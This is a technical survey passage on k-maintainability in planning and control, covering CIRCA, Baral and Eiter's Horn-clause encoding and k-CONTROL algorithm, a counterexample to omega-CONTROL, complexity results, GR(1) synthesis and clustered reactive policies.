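Forcing also becomes harder when the controller cannot observe everything. It must then make the same decision after all histories it cannot tell apart, although an event it should force after one may be wrong to force after another. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) shows that one cannot find the right decision by combining the sets of events to force after each history, as the classical theory does with the events to switch off.

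*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes CIRCA, a system that plans a robot's reactions and guarantees that they meet their deadlines. Its model distinguishes instantaneous events, which may happen at any moment, from processes that take at least some minimum time. An action can pre-empt a process if the action's longest possible delay is shorter than that minimum. Nothing can pre-empt an instantaneous event, so CIRCA requires a set of states from which no such event leads to failure or out of the set. This is the condition for k = 0, applied only to changes that leave no time to react.

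In the main example, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt and has to push a button within thirty seconds of an emergency light coming on. No policy can keep the light off, but one can ensure that the robot always pushes the button in time. To guarantee this, the planner uses each reaction's worst-case delay, which is the longest interval between two checks plus the longest time needed to test and act. For the reaction that places a rectangular part in the box, these are 11.2 and 2.7 seconds, so the part may wait up to 13.9 seconds.

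CIRCA must also track the time already spent. If the robot halts its arm after the light comes on, the planner subtracts the longest possible delay before the halt from the thirty seconds. Further events do not extend this deadline, whereas in k-maintainability every event resets the counter c to 0. CIRCA can give this stronger guarantee because its model includes a minimum time before failure and a maximum time for each reaction, neither of which k-maintainability assumes.

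## How a maintaining policy is computed

Checking whether a given policy k-maintains a goal only requires following the definition. Finding such a policy is harder, because the closure depends on the policy. An action may lead quickly to E but expose the system to an outside event from which the agent cannot recover.

### Taking the shortest path

Nakamura and colleagues proposed a simple method in 2000. It keeps a list of states that the system may reach, which at first contains only the start states. For each state on the list, it finds a shortest path to E that uses only the agent's actions, and the first action of that path becomes the policy's action in that state. It then adds to the list the state this action leads to and every state an outside event can lead to. The method succeeds when it has processed every state on the list, and fails if any of them has no such path to E.

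The path has to be a shortest one, because paths that merely have no superfluous steps can combine into a loop. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a door in the hall or a door in the kitchen. From the hall, it can go to the kitchen and leave from there, and from the kitchen, it can go to the hall and leave from there. Neither path has a step that could be left out, but a policy that combined their first steps would send the robot back and forth forever. With shortest paths this cannot happen, because each undisturbed step brings the agent one step closer to E.

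Any policy that this method returns maintains the goal, but the method can fail even when such a policy exists. In the six-state system, the shortest path from b to h is the shortcut through f, so the method assigns a′ to b. It must then handle f, and also g, because an outside event can move the system from f to g. Since g is a dead end with no path to h, the method reports failure, although an agent that takes the long route through c and d 3-maintains the goal.

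Baral and Eiter point out that an ordinary search would have to backtrack here. Whenever a choice let an event lead to a dead end, the search would have to undo that choice and try another. This could take a very long time, since a system with two possible actions in each of thirty states has more than a billion policies.

The method cannot fail in this way if the agent can reach E from every state, as in the two-buffer system when the goal is to empty both buffers. But even then, the policy it computes may have a larger k than necessary. In state (3, 1), with three objects in buffer 1 and one in buffer 2, a shortest path can start by either moving an object or processing one, so the method may choose either. An agent that always moves objects when it can has the nine-step guarantee described earlier, while one that always processes first has the seven-step guarantee.

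### Describing a good policy in clauses

Baral and Eiter avoid the search by translating the problem into propositional logic as a set of clauses, which are simple logical conditions on propositions that may be true or false. An assignment of truth values that satisfies every clause is called a model. If a model exists, so does a k-maintaining policy, and one can read the policy off the model.

For each state s there are k + 1 propositions, s₀ to sₖ. Baral and Eiter define sᵢ to mean that the agent can get from s to E in at most i of its own steps, and that it can also get to E within k steps from every state the system may reach from s. The second condition is needed because f in the six-state system meets the first, and the agent should avoid f. A state is *usable* if sₖ is true, which means that the policy may let the system enter it.

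If every action has only one possible result, six groups of clauses are enough:

| Group | Clause | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sⱼ ⇒ sⱼ₊₁ | every state s, for 0 ≤ j < k |
| 1 | s₀ | start states in E |
| 2 | sₖ ⇒ s′ₖ | whenever an outside event can lead from s to s′ |
| 3 | sᵢ ⇒ s′ᵢ₋₁ for at least one s′ to which an agent action leads from s | every state s outside E, for 1 ≤ i ≤ k |
| 4 | sₖ | start states outside E |
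| 5 | not s₀ | every state outside E |

Groups 1 and 4 make the start states usable, and group 2 ensures that events lead from usable states only to usable states. Group 3 requires the agent to have an action that brings it one step closer to E. The state s′ that this action leads to is also usable, since s′ᵢ₋₁ implies s′ₖ by group 0, so group 2 applies to s′ as well. This keeps the agent from taking a shortcut through f, even though it would be there for only one step.

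To show that the clauses are correct, suppose first that some policy k-maintains E. For each state s in the policy's closure, let d be the largest number of steps the policy may take to reach E from s when no outside event occurs. If sᵢ is true for every i from d to k, and all other propositions are false, then all six groups of clauses hold. Group 2 holds because events cannot lead out of the closure, and group 3 holds because each step of the policy reduces d by at least one.

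Conversely, suppose there is a model. Define the level of a state s as the smallest i for which sᵢ is true. By group 3, each usable state outside E has an action that leads to a state with a lower level. Let the policy take such an action. The system then never leaves the usable states, whatever events occur. The level starts at k or less, each undisturbed step lowers it, and only states in E can have level 0, so the agent reaches E within k undisturbed steps.

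### Reversing the propositions

Checking whether a set of clauses has a model can be very slow, because no known method always avoids a long search. Here the difficulty would come from group 3. If s₃ is true and the agent can move to either of two states, at least one of them must have level 2 or less, but the clause does not specify which.

Baral and colleagues remove the difficulty by reversing every proposition. Let s̄ᵢ be true when sᵢ is false, so that it means roughly "i steps are not enough from s". The clauses then become:

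| Group | Reversed clause | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s̄ⱼ₊₁ ⇒ s̄ⱼ | if j + 1 steps are not enough, neither are j |
| 1 | s̄₀ ⇒ contradiction | a start state in E must stay usable |
| 2 | s̄′ₖ ⇒ s̄ₖ | a state is unusable if an event can lead from it to an unusable state |
| 3 | s̄′ᵢ₋₁ for every such s′ ⇒ s̄ᵢ | i steps are not enough if i − 1 are too few from every state to which the agent can move |
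| 4 | s̄ₖ ⇒ contradiction | a start state outside E must stay usable |
| 5 | s̄₀ | outside E, zero steps are not enough |

Each clause now has at most one conclusion, which makes it a Horn clause. Horn clauses can be solved without guessing. The algorithm starts with the conclusions of clauses that have no premises, then repeatedly adds any conclusion whose premises all hold, until nothing new follows. If it derives a contradiction, no model exists. Otherwise, setting the derived propositions to true and all others to false gives a model.

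This takes time proportional to the total length of the clauses. For each clause, a program can count the premises it has not yet derived. When it derives a new proposition, it lowers the count for each clause that has that proposition as a premise, and when a count reaches zero, it adds the clause's conclusion. It never has to withdraw a conclusion, so it never backtracks.

The reversed form leaves the choice of actions until the end, which avoids the revisions that might be needed when looking for a good action in each state in the original form. A state becomes unusable only when every action in it has failed or an event can lead from it to an unusable state.

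### The six-state system solved

For k = 3, the six-state system has 24 propositions. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Group 5 gives b̄₀, c̄₀, d̄₀, f̄₀ and ḡ₀, because only h is in E.
2. The agent has no action in g, so group 3 has no premises there and gives ḡ₁, ḡ₂ and ḡ₃.
3. An event can lead from f to g, so group 2 gives f̄₃. Group 0 then gives f̄₂ and f̄₁.
4. From c the agent can move only to d, so d̄₀ gives c̄₁.
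5. From b the agent can move to c or f. Therefore c̄₀ and f̄₀ together give b̄₁, and c̄₁ and f̄₁ together give b̄₂.

Nothing else follows. In particular, b̄₃ would require c̄₂, which would require d̄₁, which would require h̄₀, and no clause leads to h̄₀. Since b̄₃ would be the only source of contradiction, the clauses have a model:

| State | Values of i that are not enough | Level | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
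| b | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | a |
| c | 0, 1 | 2 | a |
| d | 0 | 1 | a |
| f | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none | none |
| g | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none | none |
| h | none | 0 | none needed |

The levels determine the action in each state. In b, the policy takes the long route through action a, because a leads to c, which has level 2, while a′ leads to f, which has no level.

For k = 2, the same steps give b̄₂, which now contradicts group 4, so no policy can do better than three steps. In general, one can find the smallest k by trying different values.

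### Actions with several possible results

Actions with more than one possible result require a proposition for each action as well as for each state. Let s[a]ᵢ mean that the agent can get from s to E in at most i steps if it begins with action a, and let s̄[a]ᵢ again be its reversal. Three kinds of clause replace group 3 for states outside E:

- If s̄[a]ᵢ holds for every action a that the agent can take in s, then s̄ᵢ holds.
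- If s̄′ᵢ₋₁ holds for any possible result s′ of taking a in s, then s̄[a]ᵢ holds.
- If s̄[a]ᵢ₊₁ holds, then s̄[a]ᵢ holds.

So one bad result excludes an action, but a state stays usable as long as it has at least one usable action. The clauses are still Horn clauses, so the same method works.

Suppose, for example, that action a in state c may now lead to either d or f. As before, the event from f to g makes f unusable. This rules out the shortcut a′, which leads from b to f, for every number of steps up to k. It also makes c unusable, because a in c may lead to f. Action a in b leads to c, so both actions in b fail. This gives b̄ₖ, which contradicts group 4. The derivation works for every k ≥ 1, and for k = 0 the start state b is outside E, so no policy maintains the goal for any k.

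Now suppose the agent also has an action in g that leads to either f or h. The facts ḡ₁, ḡ₂ and ḡ₃ no longer follow automatically, and for k = 3 every state is usable. The shortcut from b to f, which was a mistake in the original system, is now the better choice. State b has level 2 because the agent can take this shortcut and then move to h. If an event moves the system to g on the way, the agent needs at most two steps from there.

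The policy printed for this case in the 2008 article takes the long route, with action a in state b, although the article's own clauses select a′. Both policies 3-maintain the goal, but only the one with a′ also 2-maintains it. The program output later in the article has a′.

### k-CONTROL: counters that only rise

By group 0, if i steps are not enough from a state, no smaller number is enough either. A program can therefore store one number per state instead of all these propositions. Baral and colleagues use this to turn the clauses into an ordinary algorithm, k-CONTROL.

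Let L(s) be the largest i for which s̄ᵢ has been derived so far, or −1 if there is none. The agent therefore needs at least L(s) + 1 steps from s, and s is unusable if L(s) = k. Each action a that the agent can take in a state s outside E has a similar counter, L(s, a).

The algorithm starts with L(s) = −1 for every state in E. Outside E, L(s) starts at k if the agent has no action in s, and at 0 otherwise. All the counters for actions start at 0. The algorithm then repeats three rules until nothing changes:

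1. If an event can lead from s to a state s′ with L(s′) = k, raise L(s) to k.
2. If action a can lead from s to s′, raise L(s, a) to L(s′) + 1, but never above k.
3. For each state outside E in which the agent has an action, raise L(s) to the smallest L(s, a).

Raising a counter to a value leaves it unchanged if it is already at least that high, and no rule lowers a counter. The algorithm reports failure as soon as L reaches k in a start state outside E, or rises above −1 in a start state in E. If neither happens, the policy takes an action a with the smallest L(s, a) in each usable state s outside E.

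On the original six-state system with k = 3, the counters change as follows:

| | b | c | d | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| After one round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

A third round changes nothing. In b, the counter for a is 2 and the counter for a′ is 3, so the policy takes a.

The version of k-CONTROL that Baral and Eiter published in 2004 omits the part of the second rule that raises L(s, a) when a leads to a state whose counter is already k. On this system, the counter for a′ in b therefore stays at 0, and the algorithm selects the shortcut that leads to the dead end. The 2008 version includes the missing part.

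Each counter takes only whole values from −1 to k, so it can rise at most k + 1 times. When a state's counter rises, the algorithm rechecks only the actions and events that can lead to that state, so it examines each transition about k times at most. The total time is O(k‖I‖), meaning at most a constant times k‖I‖, where ‖I‖ is the size of the input, which lists the states, actions and transitions. For a fixed k, the time is linear in the size of the input.

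The two-buffer system shows how the choice of k affects the policy. Suppose the goal is to empty both buffers, and both start empty. From a state (i, j), with i objects in buffer 1 and j in buffer 2, the agent needs at least 2i + j steps, because it has to move and process each object in buffer 1 but only process each object in buffer 2.

For k = 7, the states (3, 2) and (3, 3) are unusable, because they need eight and nine steps. Arrivals can lead to them from every state with two or three objects in buffer 2, so those states are unusable too. The eight remaining states have at most one object in buffer 2. To stay among them, the agent has to process each object before moving the next. The algorithm thus finds the policy with the smallest possible k, which using shortest paths alone did not produce.

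For k = 6, the state (3, 1) is also unusable, and so is every other state with one object in buffer 2. The agent then has nowhere to move an object from buffer 1, so every state with any objects in buffer 1 is unusable. The system starts in (0, 0), and an arrival can take it from there to one of these unusable states, so no maintaining policy exists.

| k | Usable states | Most objects allowed in buffer 2 |
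|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | no policy |
| 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 9 | 16 | 3 |

### The largest policy and smaller ones

The derivation produces the least model of the reversed clauses, in which as few propositions as possible are true. Everything the derivation adds follows from the clauses, so it is also true in every other model. A state that is unusable in the least model is therefore unusable in all of them, and no k-maintaining policy can let the system enter it.

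As a result, the policy from the least model has an action in every usable state outside E, and no policy can keep the k-step guarantee on a larger set of states that includes the given start states. Baral and colleagues point out that this makes it easy to see which start states one can add, since the same policy works for any usable start state without further computation. In the two-buffer system with k = 9, for example, both buffers may be full at the start. With k = 7, the system may start with three objects in buffer 1 and one in buffer 2, but not with two in buffer 2.

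A designer may instead want a policy with as few rules as possible. Baral and colleagues obtain one by starting from the least model and declaring further states unusable, one at a time. They keep each change only if the clauses still have a model. In the original six-state system, this procedure removes no further states, because the agent needs b, c and d to reach h.

The result is smallest only in the sense that nothing more can be removed from it. Removing states in a different order may give a result of a different size. For example, without the event from f to g, the six-state system would have two routes without dead ends. Removing f first would then leave a policy with actions in b, c and d, while removing c first would leave one with actions only in b and f.

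Baral and colleagues also express the clauses as a program for DLV, a solver for answer set programming. The user writes logical rules, and the solver returns the sets of conclusions that satisfy them, called answer sets. Their rules are the same for every system, and a list of facts describes each system's states, actions and events. Each answer set contains one policy. For the original six-state system, DLV returns only the policy that takes the long route. If the agent has a second action that leads from b to c, DLV returns two policies, one for each action.

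For the two-buffer system with k = 6 and the goal of emptying buffer 1, DLV returns 13 answer sets. One of them gives a policy for all twelve states outside E. Under this policy, the agent processes objects until buffer 2 has room for everything in buffer 1, then moves the objects across. Other answer sets may cover fewer states, because the program as written does not always compute the least model.

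### When any finite k will do

Sometimes the designer does not care how large k is, as long as some k works. Since a maintaining policy never needs more steps than there are states, one can run k-CONTROL with k equal to the number of states, n. This takes O(n‖I‖) time. Baral and colleagues propose a faster algorithm, ω-CONTROL, which does not count steps. It works with a set of states X:

1. Start with X = E.
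2. Add every state in which the agent has an action that leads only to states in X. Repeat this until X stops growing.
3. Remove every state from which an event can lead out of X, and every state outside E in which each of the agent's actions can lead out of X. Repeat this until X stops shrinking.
4. If X no longer contains all the start states, report that no policy exists. Otherwise, construct a policy by working backwards from the states in E.

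The list above corrects the published conditions, which are less precise about which actions and states they cover. Under a literal reading of those conditions, step 2 would add even dead ends, because an action that is impossible in a state has no results and so never leads out of X. Step 3 could remove a state in E merely because the agent's actions there lead elsewhere, even though the agent can stop.

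On the original six-state system, the corrected steps give the right answer. Step 2 adds b, c, d and f. Step 3 removes f because of the event that leads to g, but keeps b because action a leads to c.

Baral and colleagues state that ω-CONTROL is correct and takes linear time, but they omit the proof. A system with four states, x, y, t and z, shows that the algorithm is incorrect. The system starts in x, and the agent can move between x and y and from x to t. Only t is in E. An outside event can move the system from t to z, which is a dead end.

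No policy maintains this goal. The agent can reach E only by moving to t, and once it is there, the event may take it to z for good. But ω-CONTROL accepts x:

- Step 2 adds x, because the agent can move from it to t, and then y, because the agent can move from it to x.
- Step 3 removes t, because the event can lead to z, which is not in X.
- Step 3 then stops. The agent can still move from x to y and from y to x without leaving X, so neither state qualifies for removal.

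The final set contains x and y but no state in E. Step 4 as published works backwards from all of E, including t, so the resulting policy moves the agent from x to t, where the event can take it to the dead end.

Step 3 is wrong because it checks only whether the agent can stay in X. Step 2 found that x and y had a path to E, but that path went through t, which is no longer available. The fix is to recompute, after each round of removals, which remaining states have a path to a remaining state in E. Here no state in E is left, so x and y are removed as well.

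k-CONTROL does not make this mistake. With k = 4, the counter of z starts at 4, and the event raises the counter of t to 4. The action that leads from x to t then has a counter of 4 as well, so only the move to y is left. But each round, the counter of x becomes one more than that of y, and the counter of y one more than that of x. After four rounds both have reached 4, and the algorithm reports that no policy exists. A loop that never reaches E thus always drives its own counters up to k.

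The repaired version of ω-CONTROL may need up to n rounds, each taking linear time. It is therefore no faster in the worst case than k-CONTROL with k = n, and the linear bound that Baral and colleagues give no longer follows.

The same kind of repeated check is standard for strong cyclic plans, which let an agent keep retrying an action that may fail. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *Principles of AI Planning*, give a procedure with two nested loops. The inner loop starts from the goal states and collects every state that can reach one of them without leaving a set of candidates. The outer loop makes the collected states the new candidates and reruns the inner loop until the set stops shrinking.

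Baral, Eiter and Zhao show in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* that rising counters can also find strong cyclic plans. Only the rule for actions has to change. In k-CONTROL, an action's counter depends on its worst possible result, whereas for a strong cyclic plan it depends on the best one. If any result is unusable, the action is unusable too.

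Nebel and Mattmüller's example of a strong cyclic plan is hitting a coconut until it breaks. Any blow may leave it intact, so under k-CONTROL's rule the counter of the intact state depends on itself and rises until it reaches k. Under the changed rule, the counter depends on the blow that breaks the coconut and stays at 0.

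## What the computation costs, and how large state spaces are handled

k-CONTROL takes time proportional to k times the size of its input, but that input lists every state and transition. The two-buffer system has only sixteen states. Designers of larger systems usually describe a state by the values of variables instead, and twenty yes-or-no variables already allow more than a million states. Baral and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether a k-maintaining policy exists for each kind of input, and how much of the difficulty comes from outside events.

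### What outside events add

| | Listed states, with events | Listed states, no events | Variables, with events | Variables, no events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any k, each action has one result | P | NL | EXP | PSPACE |
| Any k, actions may have several results | P | P | EXP | EXP |
| Fixed k of at least 1 | P | below L | EXP | co-NP |

The entries are complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory they need:

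- L and NL contain problems that need only enough memory to keep track of a few positions in the input. Programs for NL may also guess. A typical NL problem is whether a network has a path from one point to another.
- P contains problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size.
- co-NP contains problems where a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm the answer "no".
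- PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a moderate amount of memory, and EXP allows exponential time.

Each entry except "below L" means that the problem is complete for its class, so it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. When the states are listed explicitly, P-completeness means that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The main drawback is that extra processors probably cannot speed up the work dramatically.

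With events, the problem stays P-complete under both restrictions in the table, even if k is 1, every action has a single result and there is only one exogenous action. If there are no events, k is 1 and every action has a single result, enough processors working in parallel could solve the problem in constant time.

This is because events increase how far ahead one has to look. Without events, the agent only has to get from each start state to E within k steps, so for k = 1 it is enough to look one step ahead. With events, the agent must also be able to recover from wherever each successive event leaves it, so the answer may depend on states far from the start, however small k is.

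Baral and colleagues prove the P-completeness result by making a maintenance problem imitate a logical derivation. Suppose that b and c are facts, and that a rule derives a from b and c together. To find out whether a follows, they build a system that starts in a state where the agent has to justify a:

1. The agent chooses a rule that has a as its conclusion. This takes it straight to a state in E, so one step is enough.
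2. The exogenous action can then move the system to a state where the agent has to justify b. If it happens again before the agent acts, the agent has to justify c instead.
3. If the agent justifies something by citing a fact, no further event can happen. If no rule or fact is available, the agent has no action and is stuck outside E.

Each state also includes a limit on how many more rules can be used, which prevents circular arguments. The agent can 1-maintain E exactly when a follows from the rules and facts.

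Here, the exogenous action selects which premise the agent has to justify, so it imitates an action with an uncertain result, even though every action in the system has only one possible result. It also pushes the system out of E after each repair, so a sequence of one-step repairs can represent a derivation of any length.

If actions can have several results, a simpler system needs no event. Choosing a rule may then lead to any of its premises, and E contains the facts. But the whole derivation is then a single repair, so k has to be large. This is why a fixed k makes the problem easier only when there are no events.

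Baral and colleagues sketch this simpler system but give a different proof for the case without events, and that proof fails. Their proof turns the event in the first system into an additional outcome of the agent's actions. The agent's first action there already leads to E, and with no event to move it out of E, the agent succeeds whenever any rule has a as its conclusion. The result is still correct, because the simpler system gives a valid proof.

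The table starts at k = 1. The case k = 0 is the strict invariant, which can be checked by searching for a path out of E that uses only events. This search is in NL when the states are listed explicitly and in PSPACE when they are described by variables. Allowing the agent a single step of repair raises the complexity to P and EXP, respectively.

### When variables describe the states

An EXP-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case. The complexity rises from P to EXP because the input is a shorter description, which a program may have to expand into exponentially many states.

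The co-NP entry is an exception to this pattern. If k is fixed and there are no events, a designer can prove that the agent fails by listing one bad result for each of its actions, then one for each action available after that, for k levels. A SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a set of clauses, can handle such a problem. Once events are possible, there is probably no efficient translation into clauses in general.

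One might try to remove events from the model by adding their effects to the agent's actions, so that an action can lead to any state that events could produce right after it. In the two-buffer system with capacity n, up to n arrivals can follow one action, so the number of transitions grows from about n² to about n³. Baral and colleagues also mention a translation that records how many steps the agent has taken since the last event, which multiplies the number of states by k. They did not know whether a translation could avoid adding states.

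### The buffer experiments of 2008

Baral and colleagues tested their methods on the two-buffer system, where the goal was to empty both buffers. They varied the capacity and k, and measured how long each program took to decide whether a policy exists. They ran the tests on a desktop with a 2.53 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory.

The SAT method writes out the original clauses for the zChaff solver. The Horn method writes out the reversed clauses for DLV, the answer set solver. Another method gives DLV the general rules with variables, and DLV then applies them to the system. The table shows some of the times in seconds. The system starts in (1, 1) for capacities 10 and 20, and in (3, 5) for capacity 30.

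| Capacity | k | SAT | Horn with DLV | k-CONTROL | General rules in DLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,634 | 13.1 | 153 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 45 | 4,275 | 26.9 | 940 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 50 | out of memory | 40.6 | 1,065 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 70 | out of memory | out of memory | 1,387 | 43.2 |

These times reflect the programs more than the methods. At capacity 20, the SAT method took 1,634 seconds, all but 3.4 of them spent writing the clauses. Baral and colleagues suspect that the slow step was converting names into the numbers that zChaff requires. For k-CONTROL, the system at capacity 20 has 1,640 transitions, so the algorithm needs roughly 100,000 checks for k = 60, which should not take two and a half minutes. Baral and colleagues attribute the slowness to the data structures in their Java program.

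The article gives 2 × capacity + 1 as the smallest possible k for both start states, which is correct for (1, 1) but not for (3, 5). By the earlier count for the two buffers, the agent may need 2 × capacity + c steps to empty both, where c is the largest number of objects that buffer 2 holds in any state of the closure. From (1, 1), the agent can keep c at 1. From (3, 5), c is at least 5 from the start, so the smallest k is 2 × capacity + 5.

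The experiments could not reveal the mistake, because the tests from (3, 5) increased k in steps of five. At capacity 20, the programs found no policy for k = 40 but found one for k = 45. Both formulas predict this, since one gives 41 and the other 45.

Baral and colleagues also tested whether some finite k would suffice, with capacities up to 100. At capacity 100, which gives 10,201 states, DLV with general rules took 18 to 24 seconds. Their implementation of ω-CONTROL exceeded the 10,000-second limit at capacities of 80 and above. None of the four test cases could have exposed the error in ω-CONTROL described earlier, because the algorithm goes wrong only after removing states from which an event leads out of its set, and in these tests arrivals never lead out of it.

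### General methods for temporal goals

A temporal formula can express k-maintainability, so one could also give that formula to a general program that builds policies from temporal formulas. How much more computation would this take than an algorithm designed only for k-maintainability?

*Planning Control Rules for Reactive Agents* (Kabanza, Barbeau and St-Denis, 1997) uses the method mentioned earlier, rewriting the formula after each state. According to Baral and colleagues, the general algorithm splits "now, or in one step, or in two steps" into separate cases, so a state may need up to 2ᵏ different labels, which is more than a quintillion for k = 60. If the algorithm keeps the cases together, about k labels are enough. It would still need a more efficient search, and the designer would first have to remove from the model events that can occur in any order.

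Pnueli and Rosner's algorithm of 1989 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, but its running time can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to two translations. The first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a history and checks whether it satisfies the formula. The second makes the automaton deterministic, so that its current state and the next input determine a single next state. Each translation can increase the size exponentially.

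For k-maintainability, one can avoid both translations, because the counter of undisturbed steps outside E is already a small deterministic automaton. It needs only k + 1 values, the last of which means failure. Adding it to the system produces a game in which the agent must avoid failure. This game is about k times as large as the original system, and standard algorithms solve such games in linear time. A general method can therefore match k-CONTROL if the designer supplies the counter.

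Bloem and colleagues instead restrict the formulas. Their class, GR(1), consists of formulas of this form:

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

The p's are assumptions about the environment, and the q's are guarantees by the agent. With N states, the algorithm takes on the order of mnN² steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses a version that also has invariants, which may contain any finite number of "next" operators. The corrected k-step formula is an invariant of this kind, so it can be expressed in this version without any □◇ part.

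It would be a mistake to express the goal through the □◇ part, as "if windows of k undisturbed steps occur infinitely often, then f holds infinitely often". An agent could waste any finite number of windows and still satisfy this condition. If the windows ever stopped for good, the agent would not have had to use any of them.

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, illustrate the same weakness with a vacuum robot that has to keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut forever, the robot no longer has to visit any room. It can even block a door so that it never opens. They propose a robot that estimates from experience which doors keep opening and increasingly chooses the best strategy for those doors. In their tests, it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. In k-maintainability, each pause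 counts separately, so a missed pause does not excuse the agent from using the next one.

More recent tools avoid much of this computation by working with conditions on finite histories, whose automata are usually small in practice. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first solvers for logics that extend such conditions to endless histories. The designer states a condition and whether it must hold for every initial part of the history, for infinitely many of them, or in one of two other ways. The k-step guarantee is of the first kind, because it requires that no initial part end with k undisturbed steps that never visit E.

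One of their solvers first converts conditions of this kind into the harder "infinitely many" kind. The other handles them directly and was often, though not always, faster. Both represent sets of states by formulas instead of listing the states. Designers can also write formulas in ordinary temporal logic and translate them for these solvers. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to do this in linear time for any formula already in a certain normal form.

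When no strategy can meet every requirement on a list, some programs look for the best subset that a strategy can guarantee. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) tests such programs, and four variants each solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of 1,145 problems within five minutes per problem. In the worst case, the running time is still exponential in the length of the formula, and doubly exponential for some of these logics, so a particular large system may be unmanageable despite these results.

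### Policies that issue several actions

Another way to handle a large system is to start from an existing policy and keep only the information that the policy uses. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* (Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, 2017) does this for agents that cannot see everything around them.

In the main example, an agent looks for a person in a supermarket. It knows the layout, but not where the person is. Its policy is to walk along one row from aisle to aisle, cross over at the end and come back along the other row. If it sees the person, it walks towards them. The person may be walking around, so the agent may never catch up. The question is whether the agent reaches the person once they stand still for long enough.

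Unlike the 2008 model, this model allows the agent and the environment to act at the same moment, and either may do nothing. If the model never allows both to act at once and every plan has one action, its definition of k-maintainability agrees with the original one.

Second, the policy returns plans, which are sequences of actions such as all the moves to the next aisle. An event can now occur partway through, and the model distinguishes three outcomes:

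1. The agent completes the plan.
2. An event makes the rest of the plan impossible, for instance by blocking the way, and the agent stops.
3. The agent reaches a state from which a new plan would lead to the main goal if the environment stayed still, so it abandons the old plan.

Saribatur and colleagues call the states in which the agent chooses its next plan "checkpoints". The closure contains only checkpoints, and k limits how many plans the agent carries out, not how many individual actions.

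The difference matters for their result on a supermarket of five by nine squares, where the policy 9-maintains the goal of finding the person. They explain this as the person standing still for at least nine steps, but nine moves are not always enough, because opposite corners of the grid are twelve moves apart if the agent moves one square at a time. The person may have to stand still for as long as it takes to carry out nine whole plans. Converting such a k into a length of time therefore also requires a limit on the length of a plan.

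### Merging states that the policy treats alike

The supermarket has a separate state for every combination of the agent's position and the person's. The policy depends only on where the agent is and what it can see, so many of these states lead to the same plan. Saribatur and colleagues merge states into clusters, but only states for which the policy returns the same plans.

Saribatur, in *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments for Action Languages*, illustrates the idea with a smaller example. An agent has to get from the top left to the top right of a grid with two rows and three columns. A sliding door blocks the way into the last column in one of the rows. The agent goes right whenever it can, and otherwise up or down. It starts too far away to see the door, so the two start states, one for each door position, become a single cluster. The policy 4-maintains the goal, because if the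 door stays in the top row the agent needs four moves: right, down, right and up.

Merging states can also remove information the agent needs. Suppose the agent has searched two aisles without seeing the person. If the person has not moved, they must be in one of the other aisles. But if a cluster includes only what the agent sees now, the model allows the person to be anywhere out of sight, including the aisles just searched. The search might then never end in the model, even if the person stood still.

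Saribatur and colleagues therefore add a second part to each cluster to record where the person could be, based on what the agent saw earlier and whether anything has moved since. They reduce the environment's actions to two, "something moved" and "nothing moved", which are enough to identify the pauses that k-maintainability refers to.

They prove that if the policy k-maintains the goal in the clustered model, it also does so in the original one. The proof relies on two facts. Every sequence of checkpoints in the original system has a counterpart among the clusters, so the clustered model omits nothing that can happen, and a cluster counts as satisfying the goal only if every state in it does. In her project report, Saribatur had counted a cluster as satisfying the goal if at least one of its states did, so she needed an extra condition to rule out false successes.

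The converse of the theorem does not hold, so a failure in the clustered model may not occur in the real system. Suppose a cluster contains two states, s and t, and the system can enter s but never t. If an event can lead from t to a dead end, the clustered model includes a path through the cluster to the dead end that the real system can never take.

The reverse does hold if the clustering is "proper", meaning that whenever one cluster leads to another, every state in the second has a predecessor in the first. Every path through the clusters then corresponds to a path in the original system. The cluster with s and t is not proper, because nothing leads to t. Without this condition, a designer has to check whether a reported failure can occur in the original system before rejecting the policy.

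Testing the policy in a supermarket where the person never moves is also not enough, because a moving person can create situations that never arise there. Under some further assumptions, a policy that k-maintains the goal in the clustered model also succeeds within k steps when nothing else moves. But a policy that succeeds when nothing else moves may not k-maintain the goal in the clustered model.

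When variables describe the states, checking whether a given policy k-maintains a goal is PSPACE-complete in this model. Finding such a policy is NEXPTIME-complete, even if plans have to be reasonably short. NEXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time if it may also guess, so this problem is probably harder than the EXP-complete problem of 2008. The extra difficulty apparently comes from the third outcome of a plan, in which the agent abandons it partway. Whether that happens depends on what the policy would do in the state the agent has reached, so judging a plan now requires knowing the rest of the policy.

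Clustering does not improve these worst cases in general, since there may be almost as many clusters as states. But both problems become much easier if clustering reduces the number of states exponentially. In the simplest setting, a program can then solve either one in polynomial time with a small number of calls to a SAT solver, mainly to find out which clusters can lead to which.

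## Guarantees for disturbances that do not pause

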